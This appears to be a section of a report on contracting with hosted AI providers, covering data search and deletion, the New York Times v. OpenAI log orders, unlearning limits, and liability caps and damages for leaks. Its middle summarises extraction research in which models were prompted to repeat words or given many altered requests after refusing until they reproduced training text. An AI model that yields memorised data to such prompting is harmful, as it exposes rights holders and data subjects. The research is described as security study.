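Companies that sell data discovery software usually use "data discovery" to mean an inventory of the customer's own systems. The insurer might scan its shared drives for bank details and medical reports before connecting a hosted model to them. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, advise companies to also list what their use of AI produces, including prompts, outputs, embeddings and retention settings. The insurer cannot use an inventory to retrieve data it has already sent, but it needs one to know what to ask the provider to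 find and remove.

In a contract with a provider, data discovery means a search of the provider's systems at the customer's request. In a lawsuit, discovery is the stage at which each side can make the other hand over evidence. A court can then order a provider to keep files that a customer wants deleted, even if the customer is not involved in the case, as happened to many of OpenAI's users in 2025.

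### Searching the provider's systems

The request number is the most useful thing to search by, but some of the provider's systems need another identifier.

| Where a copy may be | What the provider could search by | What gets in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logs | Request number, account or date | Older logs may be compressed |
| Caches | Hash of the exact text | Little, since caches usually expire within a day |
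| Uploaded files and batches | File or batch number | Staff forget that they uploaded them |
| Backups | Date and system | Removing one file can mean rebuilding the whole backup |
| Review queues | Request number | A reviewer may have copied text into a case file |
| Subprocessors' systems | The provider's request number, if it was passed on | Each company may use its own numbers |
| Fine-tuned models | Model number and training file | The provider can delete the whole model but not one claim |
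| General models | Lists of training datasets | The weights have no index |

Recent logs are much easier to search than old ones. In a court brief, OpenAI (2025) said that it compresses ChatGPT conversations before putting them into long-term storage, and can then search them only by limited metadata, such as the date. It said that to find every chat that mentions The New York Times, it would have to decompress and process billions of chats. The newspapers and other publishers suing OpenAI, who file together as News Plaintiffs (2026), say that it first keeps the logs in searchable tables for 30 days. A customer that suspects a problem should therefore ask for a search within weeks.

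If the provider deletes a claim file and later restores a system from a backup made before the deletion, the file comes back. To prevent this, the provider can keep a list of deleted requests by number and delete them again after every restoration.

Copies held by subprocessors are easy to miss because the customer may not know who has them. Bridge and colleagues define a subprocessor broadly enough to include cloud companies and model developers, so a search duty using their definition would cover the whole chain. But the search would work only if each company passed on a number that the next one recorded. A Notion customer, for example, would have had to ask Notion, which would have had to ask Fireworks.

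De-identification can make all these searches fail. Once the provider removes the account and request numbers from a claim file, it can no longer list everything that came from the insurer. If it also replaces the names, a search for the claimant finds nothing. Venable warns that the file can still contain confidential information.

A provider could keep a private table that links each de-identified record to its original request, so that it can find and delete the record. But anyone with the table could also identify the people in the records. An insurer that lets its provider keep "irreversibly anonymised" data is therefore giving up any realistic chance of getting it deleted later.

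### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training on its articles, and other publishers followed. They wanted to use ChatGPT's logs to show how often it reproduced their work. In January 2025 they asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting the relevant logs. According to the news plaintiffs, OpenAI replied that it had no way to preserve only the conversations that referred to their content.

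On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to set aside and keep all output logs it would normally have deleted. Maatman and colleagues explain that these included chats users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws gave them a right to have erased. Wang thought it was too early to decide whether the order was proportionate, and refused within days to narrow it.

The order affected only some business customers. The table combines the list in OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) with the terms of a later order to hand over 20 million chats, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

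| Product | Had to be preserved in 2025 | In the 20 million chats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team, later called Business | Yes | No |
| API without zero data retention (ZDR) | Yes | No |
| API with ZDR | No | No |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | No |

If the insurer had sent claim files through the ordinary API that summer, OpenAI would have kept them past the usual 30 days. The order would not have affected an insurer with ZDR, because OpenAI had no stored copy of its files. Wang confirmed on May 27 that Enterprise accounts were exempt. According to News Plaintiffs, OpenAI had said it did not have "possession, custody, or control" of those customers' logs.

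The two sides eventually negotiated an end to the order. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new data as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had listed.

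In October 2025 OpenAI said that it was still storing some user data from April to September, even though the order had ended. Only a small legal and security team could open it, and only to meet legal obligations.

The parties dispute whether OpenAI fully obeyed. In July 2026 the news plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI for continuing to delete logs after May 2025, including about 5 percent of those chosen for the sample of 20 million. OpenAI replied that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

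The publishers accuse OpenAI of having destroyed nearly all its API logs since the lawsuit began. That may be a serious failure to preserve evidence, but OpenAI had promised its API customers that it would delete the logs, so the accusation should reassure business customers.

### The 20 million chats

The publishers also wanted to read the logs. They first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations and later asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a start. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and left out deleted and temporary chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill.

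In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' work. OpenAI cites the publishers' own estimate that these make up 0.001 to 0.006 percent of all chats, which would be 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million. Wang ordered the company to hand over the whole sample, because the other chats could help show whether OpenAI's use of the articles was fair.

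OpenAI appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, who upheld the order on January 5, 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the protections the court considered sufficient: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and an existing court order restricting how the parties could use the evidence. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it complied.

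OpenAI had argued that removing names would not make the chats harmless. Its software took out names, contact details and identifying numbers, but would leave a user's trading strategy in place. The insurer's rules for spotting fraud would also have remained if an employee had pasted them into a personal account.

OpenAI's software made more than 19 billion redactions, around a thousand for each conversation, and Wang called the result unusable. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in late January. News Plaintiffs say it still hid some of their own names and web addresses, which made it harder to search for their articles. An insurer looking for its claims in a de-identified dataset could have the same difficulty.

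In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers say that by June 2023 OpenAI had assembled and de-identified 78 million conversations for its own tests of how often ChatGPT repeated copyrighted text. They say it also searched its API logs for examples from the Times's complaint soon after the lawsuit began. But an OpenAI engineer told the court in 2025 that the company had no system for searching a large set of logs for particular content and would need to design one.

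OpenAI disputes the publishers' account, and much of their evidence is redacted in the public filing. Whichever side is right, the dispute shows customers that a provider that says "We cannot search for that" might mean that the search is impossible, that it would be expensive, or that nobody has checked what another team has already built. The contract should list the searches the provider can run on the day it signs, and the provider should demonstrate them on a test file.

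### What a deletion clause has to allow for

OpenAI promises to delete data within 30 days, except data it is legally required to keep. Customers cannot negotiate this exception away, because a provider cannot promise to disobey a court.

The insurer can negotiate what the provider must do when such an order arrives. The provider could agree to tell the insurer promptly where the law allows, store the affected files separately, stop using them for anything else, and delete them when the order ends. Data Privacy and Security Insider adds that a contract should cover how the provider would de-identify and hand over data if a court demanded it. Prompt notice matters most, because the insurer has a chance to persuade the court to exempt medical reports only if it hears about the order in time.

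In this case, whether the provider kept a customer's data depended more on the type of account than on anything the user did afterwards. The provider kept ChatGPT chats even after users pressed "delete", but it had stored no chats from customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Location also mattered. A European insurer could have had its files released from the order months before an American competitor.

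Anthropic's logs, like OpenAI's, have become evidence. In a case brought by music publishers, a court ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of five million prompts and replies. OpenAI points out that Anthropic had offered to produce that whole sample.

### Why a model's weights are hard to search

A provider that trains on the insurer's files has a dataset and a model. An auditor can search the dataset for the insurer's text, but even that can be slow.

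In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no efficient tools for searching its training data. The publishers' lawyers and experts had to search it on laptops in a room in San Francisco. That November they reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one of the machines. The publishers now say that OpenAI had its own tools for finding their articles all along. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes a lawyer for the Daily News who accuses OpenAI of two years of "misrepresentations" about this.

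The model is much harder to search. Training repeatedly takes a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts it, and adjusts billions of weights slightly to reduce the error. Every claim file in a batch affects the same weights as the other text in it, and later batches adjust those weights again. No group of weights corresponds to a single file, so the provider cannot look up the file or delete it from the model.

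The provider can remove the files completely by training the model again without them. At 25,000 tokens each, the insurer's files would make up less than 0.1 percent of a training set of 15 trillion tokens, but the provider would have to repeat the training on all the rest.

### Getting text back out of a model

Researchers can sometimes find out what a model has memorised by prompting it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it began to produce other text, some of it copied from its training data. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data with about $200 of queries.

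More recent work has recovered whole books. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (January 2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models by giving each the opening of a book and asking it to continue. If a model refused, they tried many altered versions of the request. Once it began to reproduce the book, they kept asking for more, then measured how much of the original they had recovered in long, nearly exact passages.

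Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 77 and 70 percent of the first Harry Potter book without altered requests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed altered requests, but then reproduced almost 96 percent of one book. GPT-4.1 took far more attempts and soon refused to continue, after reproducing about 4 percent. That low figure shows that OpenAI's safeguards worked better, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 had memorised less.

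Claim files are much less exposed than these books. A famous novel may appear in the training data many times, in full copies and in quotations, while a claim file might appear once. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models produced a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. The researchers who tested the books also had the text, so they knew how to begin and could check the result. A stranger would not have the start of a claimant's medical report and could not tell a real report from an invented one.

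The insurer's instructions are more at risk than any claimant's file. If its software adds the same fraud-detection rules to every request, the provider receives those rules 400,000 times. Unless the developer removed the duplicates before training, the rules would be among the easiest passages to memorise. Fine-tuning also increases the risk, because it often uses the same examples several times.

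A provider can reduce the danger by filtering what the model returns. OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating books and news articles, and the 88 million logs date from before that filter. Such a filter protects the insurer from a competitor who queries the model, but the memorised text stays in the weights.

Bridge and colleagues treat unintended memorisation of customer data as an "AI Security Incident", which the provider must report. This requirement is useful, but a provider that never tests for memorisation will not find any incidents to report.

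### Unlearning

Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove the effect of particular material from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A simple method reverses the usual training step by adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. The provider also trains the model on other text to preserve its general ability.

These methods can change a model's output while leaving much of the information in place. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed this using quantization, which stores each weight with less precision and which companies often use to make models cheaper to run. After unlearning, models still retained an average of 21 percent of the material they were supposed to forget. Rounding the weights to four bits each raised this to 83 percent, because the unlearning had changed the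 weights so little that rounding undid most of it.

Deeb and Roger (2024) used a different test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They took a model that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts and retrained it on some of them. This should not have restored the other facts if they had been removed, but the model recovered 88 percent of its original accuracy on them.

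Removal methods have improved since. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues first made a model suppress the unwanted material, then trained a partly randomised copy to imitate it. The copy learned the model's behaviour but much less of the knowledge being suppressed. It resisted relearning that material about as well as a model trained from scratch on clean data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computing power. The experiment used small models, and a provider would hardly spend more than half the cost of a frontier model to remove one customer's files. In August 2026 Dinneen and Vagle still judged that deleting information from a model was far harder than deleting it from a database.

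Weak unlearning and an output filter may be enough if the insurer fears that a competitor will get a claimant's details out of the model, because the competitor cannot alter the weights. They are not enough if the insurer distrusts the provider, which can retrain the model at any time.

Unlearning also requires someone to specify what the model should forget. The insurer can supply a list of medical reports, but it can't easily list everything a model might have learned from them about staged accidents.

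### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models built with its users' photos. In 2022 it made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, pay $1.5 million and delete algorithms built with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without parental consent.

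The case closest to the insurer's fears is from 2023, when the FTC accused Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, of letting staff watch customers' private videos and of using the videos to train algorithms without consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete models derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. Later that year, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed in a settlement to delete facial recognition models.

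These orders all concerned narrow systems that a company could rebuild or do without, not large general models. Thousands of businesses may rely on a single frontier model, and every user would lose it because of a breach that concerned one customer. Dinneen and Vagle doubt that a trade-secret case would end in such an order, and they think one is no more likely under state competition law.

The FTC has nevertheless claimed the power to make companies delete models. In January 2024 it warned companies that sell access to models to keep their promises about customers' data, and pointed out that it had already made other companies delete models built with unlawfully obtained data. But the insurer could only complain to the FTC, because private companies cannot sue under the FTC's main statute.

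An order to delete a smaller model is more plausible. If a provider had trained a separate claims-handling model or misuse classifier on the insurer's files, it could delete that model without disrupting its other customers. A contract could require the deletion, so that the insurer would not have to persuade a regulator to order it.

### What a data-discovery clause can promise

A provider can realistically promise to search a list of named systems by request, file and account number within a fixed time. The list should include backups, review queues and subprocessors, and the provider should update it whenever it adds a system. It should also promise to either keep those numbers on each record or delete the record at once.

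The provider's reply should describe the search, for example "We searched these nine systems for these 200 request numbers and found three records," because an auditor can check that statement. An honest provider may be unable to make the much broader claim "We hold none of your data." For each record found, the provider can give a deletion date or name the legal order or misuse investigation that prevents deletion.

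The provider can promise to delete a whole fine-tuned model and its training file. This is easiest if the provider has kept the insurer's training separate from other customers', so a customer that wants this option needs to ask for that separation before training starts.

The provider of a general model can promise to search its training datasets and its lists of them. If it finds the insurer's files, it can remove them before the next training run, filter the current model's answers, and say when it will withdraw that model. It cannot honestly promise to remove the files from a model it has already trained, so the insurer would have to seek money for that part of the harm.

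## How much of the loss from a leak will a contract pay?

Suppose a leak of all 400,000 claim files costs the insurer $25 a file, or $10 million in total, for letters to claimants, credit monitoring, lawyers and settlements. If the contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees, the provider pays at most $2 million and the insurer bears at least $8 million. The $25 is an assumption, and it leaves out losses that are hard to price, such as losses from customers leaving or a rival learning the insurer's rules for spotting fraud. Several clauses in the standard terms could also reduce the payment to well below $2 million.

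### What the standard terms pay

The main sellers of hosted models all tie their liability caps to a year of fees. The table uses the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (2026), and AWS's clause as ConductAtlas quotes it.

| Seller | Most it will pay | Losses it excludes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Consequential and indirect loss, including lost profits, goodwill and data |
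| OpenAI | Everything the customer paid in the 12 months before the event | Indirect loss, unless OpenAI broke its security or confidentiality duties |
| Google Cloud | Fees paid for the affected group of services in the 12 months before the event | Indirect loss, and lost revenue, profits, savings and goodwill |
| AWS | Amount paid for the service concerned in the previous 12 months | Indirect loss, lost profits and customers, and "the value of your content" |

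Microsoft's cap is similar but applies to each incident, according to the copy of its customer agreement on Law Insider, a library of contract clauses. Two leaks in a year could therefore cost Microsoft up to two years' fees, while OpenAI and Google would each owe no more than one year's fees for both leaks.

Of these companies, OpenAI covers the widest range of losses. If it breaches its confidentiality duties, the insurer can claim lost profits, but the $2 million cap still applies. The only exceptions to the cap are gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) shows the same exceptions in the version of the contract that took effect in January 2026.

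Google's liability cap has no exception for data breaches or breaches of confidentiality, but Google accepts unlimited liability for infringing a customer's intellectual property rights. Contracts often define those rights to include trade secrets. If Google's contract does, Google would face unlimited liability for misusing the insurer's fraud rules, but the one-year cap would still apply if it let hackers steal every claim file.

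Some exceptions to liability limits leave out customer data. Microsoft's *Online Services Supplemental Terms and Conditions*, an older document, lifted the limits for breaches of confidentiality, but the same sentence kept a 12-month cap for anything related to customer data.

All these caps depend on how much the customer has already paid. If the insurer pays monthly and the leak happens after three months, the cap is $500,000, or $1.25 a file. Lower prices reduce the cap further. At Phala's price for an open model, summarising every claim file once would cost about $21,000. A provider that charged this much and capped its liability at one year's fees would owe at most about five cents a file, even though the medical reports would be just as sensitive.

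A customer may even owe the provider money after a leak. Under OpenAI's May 2025 terms, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, without a cap, if a third party brings a claim "related to" customer content. If claimants sued OpenAI over leaked medical reports, OpenAI could argue that the insurer has to pay. An arbitrator might well reject that reading, but the clause contains no exception for leaks that are OpenAI's fault.

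Under Anthropic's and Google's contracts, the insurer does not have to indemnify the provider for claims that arise from the provider's own breach. But Anthropic promises reasonable care, so a theft by hackers that reasonable care would not have prevented may not be a breach. The insurer would then have no claim against Anthropic and might have to pay for Anthropic's defence. The insurer could close this gap by adding a sentence saying that it never indemnifies the provider for a theft from the provider's own systems.

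OpenAI also accepts no liability for beta services. A customer testing Private Inference, which is still in alpha, may therefore have OpenAI's best technical protection and no right to damages if the protection fails.

### When the value of leaked data does not count

Customers' lawyers worry most about *Silverpop Systems, Inc. v. Leading Market Technologies, Inc.* (2016), a decision by the Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court. Silverpop sent marketing emails for other companies. In November 2010, hackers accessed the data of 110 of its 1,500 customers, including Leading Market Technologies' (LMT's) list of 495,591 email addresses. LMT argued that no sensible business would now buy the list and asked Silverpop to pay the list's lost sale value.

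The contract allowed claims for direct loss but not for consequential loss, so the result depended on which kind LMT had suffered. The court assumed for the sake of argument that the list had been confidential and was now worthless. It reasoned that LMT had been paying for email marketing, and that Silverpop stored the list only to send the emails. LMT's direct loss was therefore the value of the marketing service, such as the fees it had paid. The lost value of the list was consequential, so LMT could not claim it. Data Protection Report's *Recent case highlights the dangers of consequential damage waivers in IT contracts* (2016) points out that the waiver left LMT with no damages.

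LMT also sued for negligence, which would have avoided the contract's limits. That claim failed because LMT offered no evidence of what security a company like Silverpop normally has. The court added that a duty to protect the list came only from the contract, so LMT could not base a negligence claim on a breach of the contract.

The same reasoning would hurt the insurer, which pays for summaries. The provider holds the claim files only because the model has to read them. A strict arbitrator could conclude that the direct loss is the price of some summaries and that everything else is consequential, including the cost of writing to 400,000 claimants. The decision is a limited precedent because it applied Georgia law and the appeals court did not publish it as binding. A company that sells secure storage could also hardly argue that safekeeping was incidental. But most companies buy hosted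 models for the answers rather than for storage, which puts them in LMT's position.

Customers can avoid the argument by listing the losses the provider must pay for, however a court would classify them. The insurer's list would include investigation, notices, credit monitoring, regulators' fines where the law allows, and settlements with claimants. Under Anthropic's standard terms, the insurer would also have to get the exclusion for loss of "data" removed. The list does not raise the cap, so the insurer has to negotiate that too.

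### Getting past the cap

A higher cap need not be expensive. Raising it from $2 million to $10 million exposes the provider to another $8 million in liability. If the chance of a full leak is 1 percent a year, the expected extra cost is $80,000 a year, or 4 percent of the insurer's annual fee. The provider would charge more than that to cover simultaneous claims, but many insurers would probably accept even three times that amount.

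It is less clear how often customers get such terms. Shelkey (2026), drawing on experience at the law firm Morgan Lewis, writes in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* that vendors of AI products normally cap their liability. Shelkey gives no figures, but reports that large buyers are pushing for liability that depends on results, that vendors are resisting some of their demands, and that the balance is slowly shifting where AI does critical work. Foley & Lardner suggest setting caps by use, with a higher cap where a model influences medical decisions than where it drafts documents. For leaks, it makes more sense to set caps by the type of data, because a model that only corrects spelling can still leak a medical report.

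The other way to recover more than the cap is to prove serious fault. California courts define gross negligence as a lack of even scant care, or an extreme departure from what a careful person would do. The bleach maker Clorox is trying to show something like this in a lawsuit it filed in California in July 2025. It says a hacker phoned the help desk its contractor Cognizant ran, asked for passwords, and got them without proving who was calling. Clorox claims $380 million, including about $49 million for the clean-up. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services and not for cybersecurity, which is close to the point that defeated LMT.

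The stakes are similar in Delta Air Lines' case against CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update crashed computers around the world in 2024. Delta says it lost more than $500 million, while CrowdStrike says the contract limits its liability to single-digit millions. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta's gross negligence claim go ahead. The ruling came early in the case and concerned an outage rather than a leak, so it shows only that a liability cap doesn't always end a case immediately.

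Few leaks will qualify as gross negligence. NEAR AI's failure to set a password on a control function might, but an attack that combined two unknown software flaws probably would not. LMT's failure suggests naming specific precautions in the contract, such as a second login check for anyone who can open stored prompts, to give the insurer a standard for judging the provider.

Anthropic's cap makes no exception for deliberate misuse, but California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts with American customers, may supply one. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), a company accused its manufacturer of copying its barbecue sauce in order to sell the copy to a grocery chain the company supplied. The California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury to another's person or property, but said that parties may still limit damages for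 a pure breach of contract. To avoid the cap, the insurer would therefore have to show that training on its files broke some duty beyond the contract, such as the duty not to misuse trade secrets.

### What insurance adds

The example company, itself an insurer, would buy its cyber policy from another insurer. Such a policy typically pays for investigators, notices, credit monitoring and the defence of lawsuits, which covers much of the assumed $25 a file. Policies commonly exclude the lost value of trade secrets, so the loss from leaked fraud rules would again go uncompensated.

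In January 2026, American insurers that use Verisk's standard policy wording became able to add exclusions for generative AI to their general liability policies. These policies often excluded data breaches already, which limits the new wording's effect on leaks. W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for professional liability and directors' policies. It covers any claim arising from the use of AI, so it could affect claims over a leak from a hosted model. A company that uses a hosted model should ask its broker how each of its policies treats AI, and especially whether its cyber policy covers a breach at a provider's subprocessor.

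The provider's insurance matters too, because a high liability cap does not help if the provider cannot pay. Suppose a small provider has $50 million of cover and one hack costs each of 100 customers $10 million. If the cover is split equally, each customer gets $500,000. A certificate of insurance does not reserve any of the cover for a particular customer.

Liability policies often exclude sums that a company owes only because it agreed to them in a contract, so they may not cover fixed damages. A provider that promised $25 a file might have to pay out of its own funds. That gives it more reason to be careful with the data, but also makes it more likely to refuse to agree to fixed damages.

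### Fixed sums and the penalty rule

With liquidated damages, the insurer would not have to prove or classify its loss, so it would avoid the argument in *Silverpop*. The penalty rule limits the size of the agreed sum.

American courts often follow section 356 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of contract law by the American Law Institute. Under it, a fixed sum must be reasonable given the expected or actual loss and how hard that loss is to prove. Courts treat an unreasonably large sum as a penalty and will not enforce it, so the insurer can then claim only the damages it can prove.

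To support a figure of $25 a file, the insurer could show the court its estimates for postage, monitoring and legal fees, which it should write into the contract or keep with the negotiating papers. At $500 a file, the same leak would cost the provider $200 million, and the insurer would have to explain why it expected to lose 20 times its own estimate. The insurer has more room in setting a figure for leaked know-how, because nobody can say exactly what the fraud rules are worth and the test allows for that uncertainty.

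California's civil code is slightly more favorable to customers. In a business contract, a party that challenges a fixed sum must show that it was unreasonable when the parties agreed on it. The provider therefore cannot avoid paying merely because the leak turned out to be less harmful than expected.

Under the old test in English law, a fixed sum had to be a genuine estimate of the loss. The UK Supreme Court replaced that test in *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), and courts now ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to any legitimate interest the customer has in seeing the promise kept. Talal El Makdessi had sold most of a stake in an advertising group and promised not to compete with it. If he broke that promise, he would lose later instalments of the price and have to sell his remaining shares cheaply. The court upheld both terms because the buyer had paid for goodwill that depended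 on Makdessi's loyalty and had a reason to protect it beyond recovering any particular loss.

In a case it decided at the same time, the court upheld an £85 charge against a driver who stayed too long in a free car park. The extra hour cost the company that ran the car park nothing directly. But the company had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free for other shoppers, which required a charge high enough to deter overstaying.

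This gives a customer more freedom to use damages as a deterrent. The insurer has an interest in stopping a provider from learning its fraud rules, even if it could never prove a lost sale. English courts also strongly presume that two well-advised companies with similar bargaining power know what is reasonable. But the damages still can't be set purely to punish, and a court might not see an insurer that accepted most of a large provider's standard terms as having similar bargaining power.

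A British company does not automatically get this rule, because Anthropic's terms apply Irish law to customers in the United Kingdom. In 2018 Ireland's Court of Appeal kept the older test, under which the sum has to be a genuine estimate of the loss. A customer that wants the more flexible rule has to negotiate for English law as well as for the fixed sum.

Anthropic's cap covers "any damages" related to the contract and OpenAI's covers its "total liability", so either cap would probably also limit a fixed sum, such as $25 a file, unless the contract included an exception for it.

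| What the contract provides for a leak | Most the insurer could recover | Per file | Must it prove its loss? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cap of one year's fees | $2 million | $5 | Yes |
| Cap of three years' fees | $6 million | $15 | Yes |
| Cap of five years' fees | $10 million | $25 | Yes |
| $25 a file, inside a one-year cap | $2 million | $5 | No |
| $25 a file, outside the cap | $10 million | $25 | No |

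A fixed sum usually replaces ordinary damages for the same loss. If the insurer agrees to $25 a file and the leak costs it $60 a file, it may have given up the other $35. The insurer could limit the fixed sum to costs that are easy to predict, such as notices and monitoring, and keep the right to claim any other losses it can prove. The provider would probably want a cap on its total liability in return, which would also make the clause look less like a penalty.

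### A sum for each person: the veterans' data law

In 2006, a thief stole a laptop and hard drive from the home of a US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) employee. The devices held personal data on about 26.5 million people. Congress responded that year with a law, now section 5725 of title 38 of the US Code, covering contractors that handle veterans' sensitive personal information for the VA. These contractors must promptly report any breach, including one at a subcontractor. Their contracts must also provide for liquidated damages.

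The VA's contract clause, rather than the statute, sets the amount owed for each affected person, and the VA's published contract documents have often used $37.50. The money pays for notices, a year of credit monitoring, help with fraud, and identity theft insurance. For 400,000 people the total would be $15 million, or seven and a half years of the insurer's fees. This suggests the assumed $25 is not excessive, since the VA's figure is higher even though it excludes the cost of settling lawsuits and the value of business secrets.

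Under the clause, a harmless leak can cost the contractor less than a serious one, which avoids the main weakness of a flat price per file. After a breach, the VA obtains an independent analysis of the risk that somebody will misuse the data, and the contractor's payment depends on the result. An AI contract could likewise name an assessor in advance and require the provider to pay for each person the assessor finds to be at risk.

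The VA's approach should also be enforceable under the penalty rule, because the department can show what the $37.50 pays for. The statute requires it to spend the money on credit protection, whereas a private customer could keep the payment and do nothing for the people affected.

Damages set at a sum per person work for a leak of claimants' bank details but not for a leak of the insurer's fraud rules, which concern no particular person. They also offer little protection against secret training, because the VA's clause depends on the breach coming to light, usually through the contractor's own report.

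### Can damages deter a secret breach?

A dishonest provider would compare what it gains from a breach with what it expects to pay. The breach is worthwhile if

gain > chance of paying × damages.

A provider that breaches the contract is less likely to pay damages than to be caught, because the customer also has to win its case. If the customer has a 10 percent chance of discovering secret training and then a 50 percent chance of persuading an arbitrator, the provider has a 5 percent chance of paying. If the training earns the provider $10 million, damages of $10 million would cost it $500,000 on average, leaving an average gain of $9.5 million. Damages would have to exceed $200 million to make the breach unprofitable.

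*Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) sets out the general rule that when wrongdoers sometimes escape liability, damages should rise in proportion. This rule is hard to follow in a contract. If the insurer's expected loss is $10 million, an American court may well call $200 million a penalty. The *Restatement* allows for losses that are hard to prove, but the insurer's difficulty is in proving the breach. An English court could consider the insurer's interest in deterring a breach that the insurer would rarely catch, but 20 times the loss would still be a bold request.

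Lifting the cap does not solve this problem. OpenAI's cap already does not apply to wilful misconduct, which should cover deliberate secret training, but the insurer would still recover only the loss it could prove.

One sale gives a rough idea of what AI companies will pay for a business's internal records, and so of whether a $10 million gain is realistic. Google won the auction for the business data of Spirit Airlines, an American airline that shut down in May 2026. Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, reports that a bankruptcy judge approved the $10 million sale on November 17. The dataset has about 100 million emails and half a billion messages from Microsoft Teams, the office chat program, so the price was less than two cents per message. Google plans to train AI models on the data. According to ITPro's *Google just spent $10 million in an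 auction for Spirit Airlines data*, bidding started at around $5 million, and the AI company Mercor offered $7.5 million.

A claim file is much longer than a chat message, so comparing prices per token is fairer. If Spirit's messages average 100 tokens, which is a guess, Google paid about $170 per million tokens. At that rate, the insurer's 10 billion tokens of files would be worth $1.7 million.

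| Chance that the provider has to pay | Damages needed if it gains $10 million | Damages needed if it gains $1.7 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 percent | $200 million | $34 million |
| 20 percent | $50 million | $8.5 million |
| 50 percent | $20 million | $3.4 million |

If the provider stood to make only the smaller gain, an ordinary contract could deter the breach. A payment of $10 million, or five years' fees, would be enough if the provider had at least a 17 percent chance of having to pay it. Better detection, mainly through canaries and audits, would therefore help the insurer more than a very large sum that a court might refuse to enforce.

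The Spirit price could mislead in either direction. Google only had to outbid Mercor, so it may have valued the data at far more than $10 million. The data has also been stripped of identifying details and comes from a company that no longer has secrets to protect. The insurer's fraud rules might be worth much more to a provider that sells claims software. On the other hand, a provider that can buy similar records legally has little reason to risk stealing them, so the temptation is greatest for know-how that nobody will sell.

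Such prices could also help a customer prove its loss. In *One Step v Morris-Garner* (2018), the UK Supreme Court said that when someone breaks a confidentiality agreement, a court may sometimes award the fee the two sides would have agreed for permission. The insurer could then point to what AI companies pay for comparable data, without showing that a rival took its customers. But it would receive only the ordinary price of the data, and a provider that pays that price only when it is caught still gains from the breach.

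Providers can reply that they have much more to lose than damages. A provider with 1,000 customers like the insurer, each paying $2 million a year, would lose $200 million of revenue in the first year if proof of one secret breach drove away a tenth of them. That equals the sum that no court is likely to enforce. OpenRouter's decision to cut off Phala shows how fast customers can leave when switching is easy.

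Reputation protects customers best against large-scale misuse. If the provider trained on all 1,000 customers' data, and each customer had an independent 0.5 percent chance of noticing, the probability that at least one would notice is over 99 percent. The chances would not really be independent, because a provider that paraphrased every file could defeat all the customers' canaries (marker text planted in their files) at once. But a big programme also needs more staff, any of whom might talk. Reputation is a weaker protection for a single customer whose know-how is unusually valuable, since a few engineers could copy that know-how without anyone else noticing.

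Other customers also have to hear about a breach before it can damage the provider's reputation, and the standard contracts make that harder. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms send most disputes to private arbitration, although Google's send most of them to court. OpenAI's May 2025 terms forbid either side to make "any public statement" about their relationship or the agreement without permission, and Google's have a similar rule covering press releases and social media posts. Read literally, these rules would stop an insurer that proved misuse from announcing it. Customers who rely on a provider's fear of bad publicity should negotiate a right to publish any finding that it misused their data, which would not hurt an honest provider.

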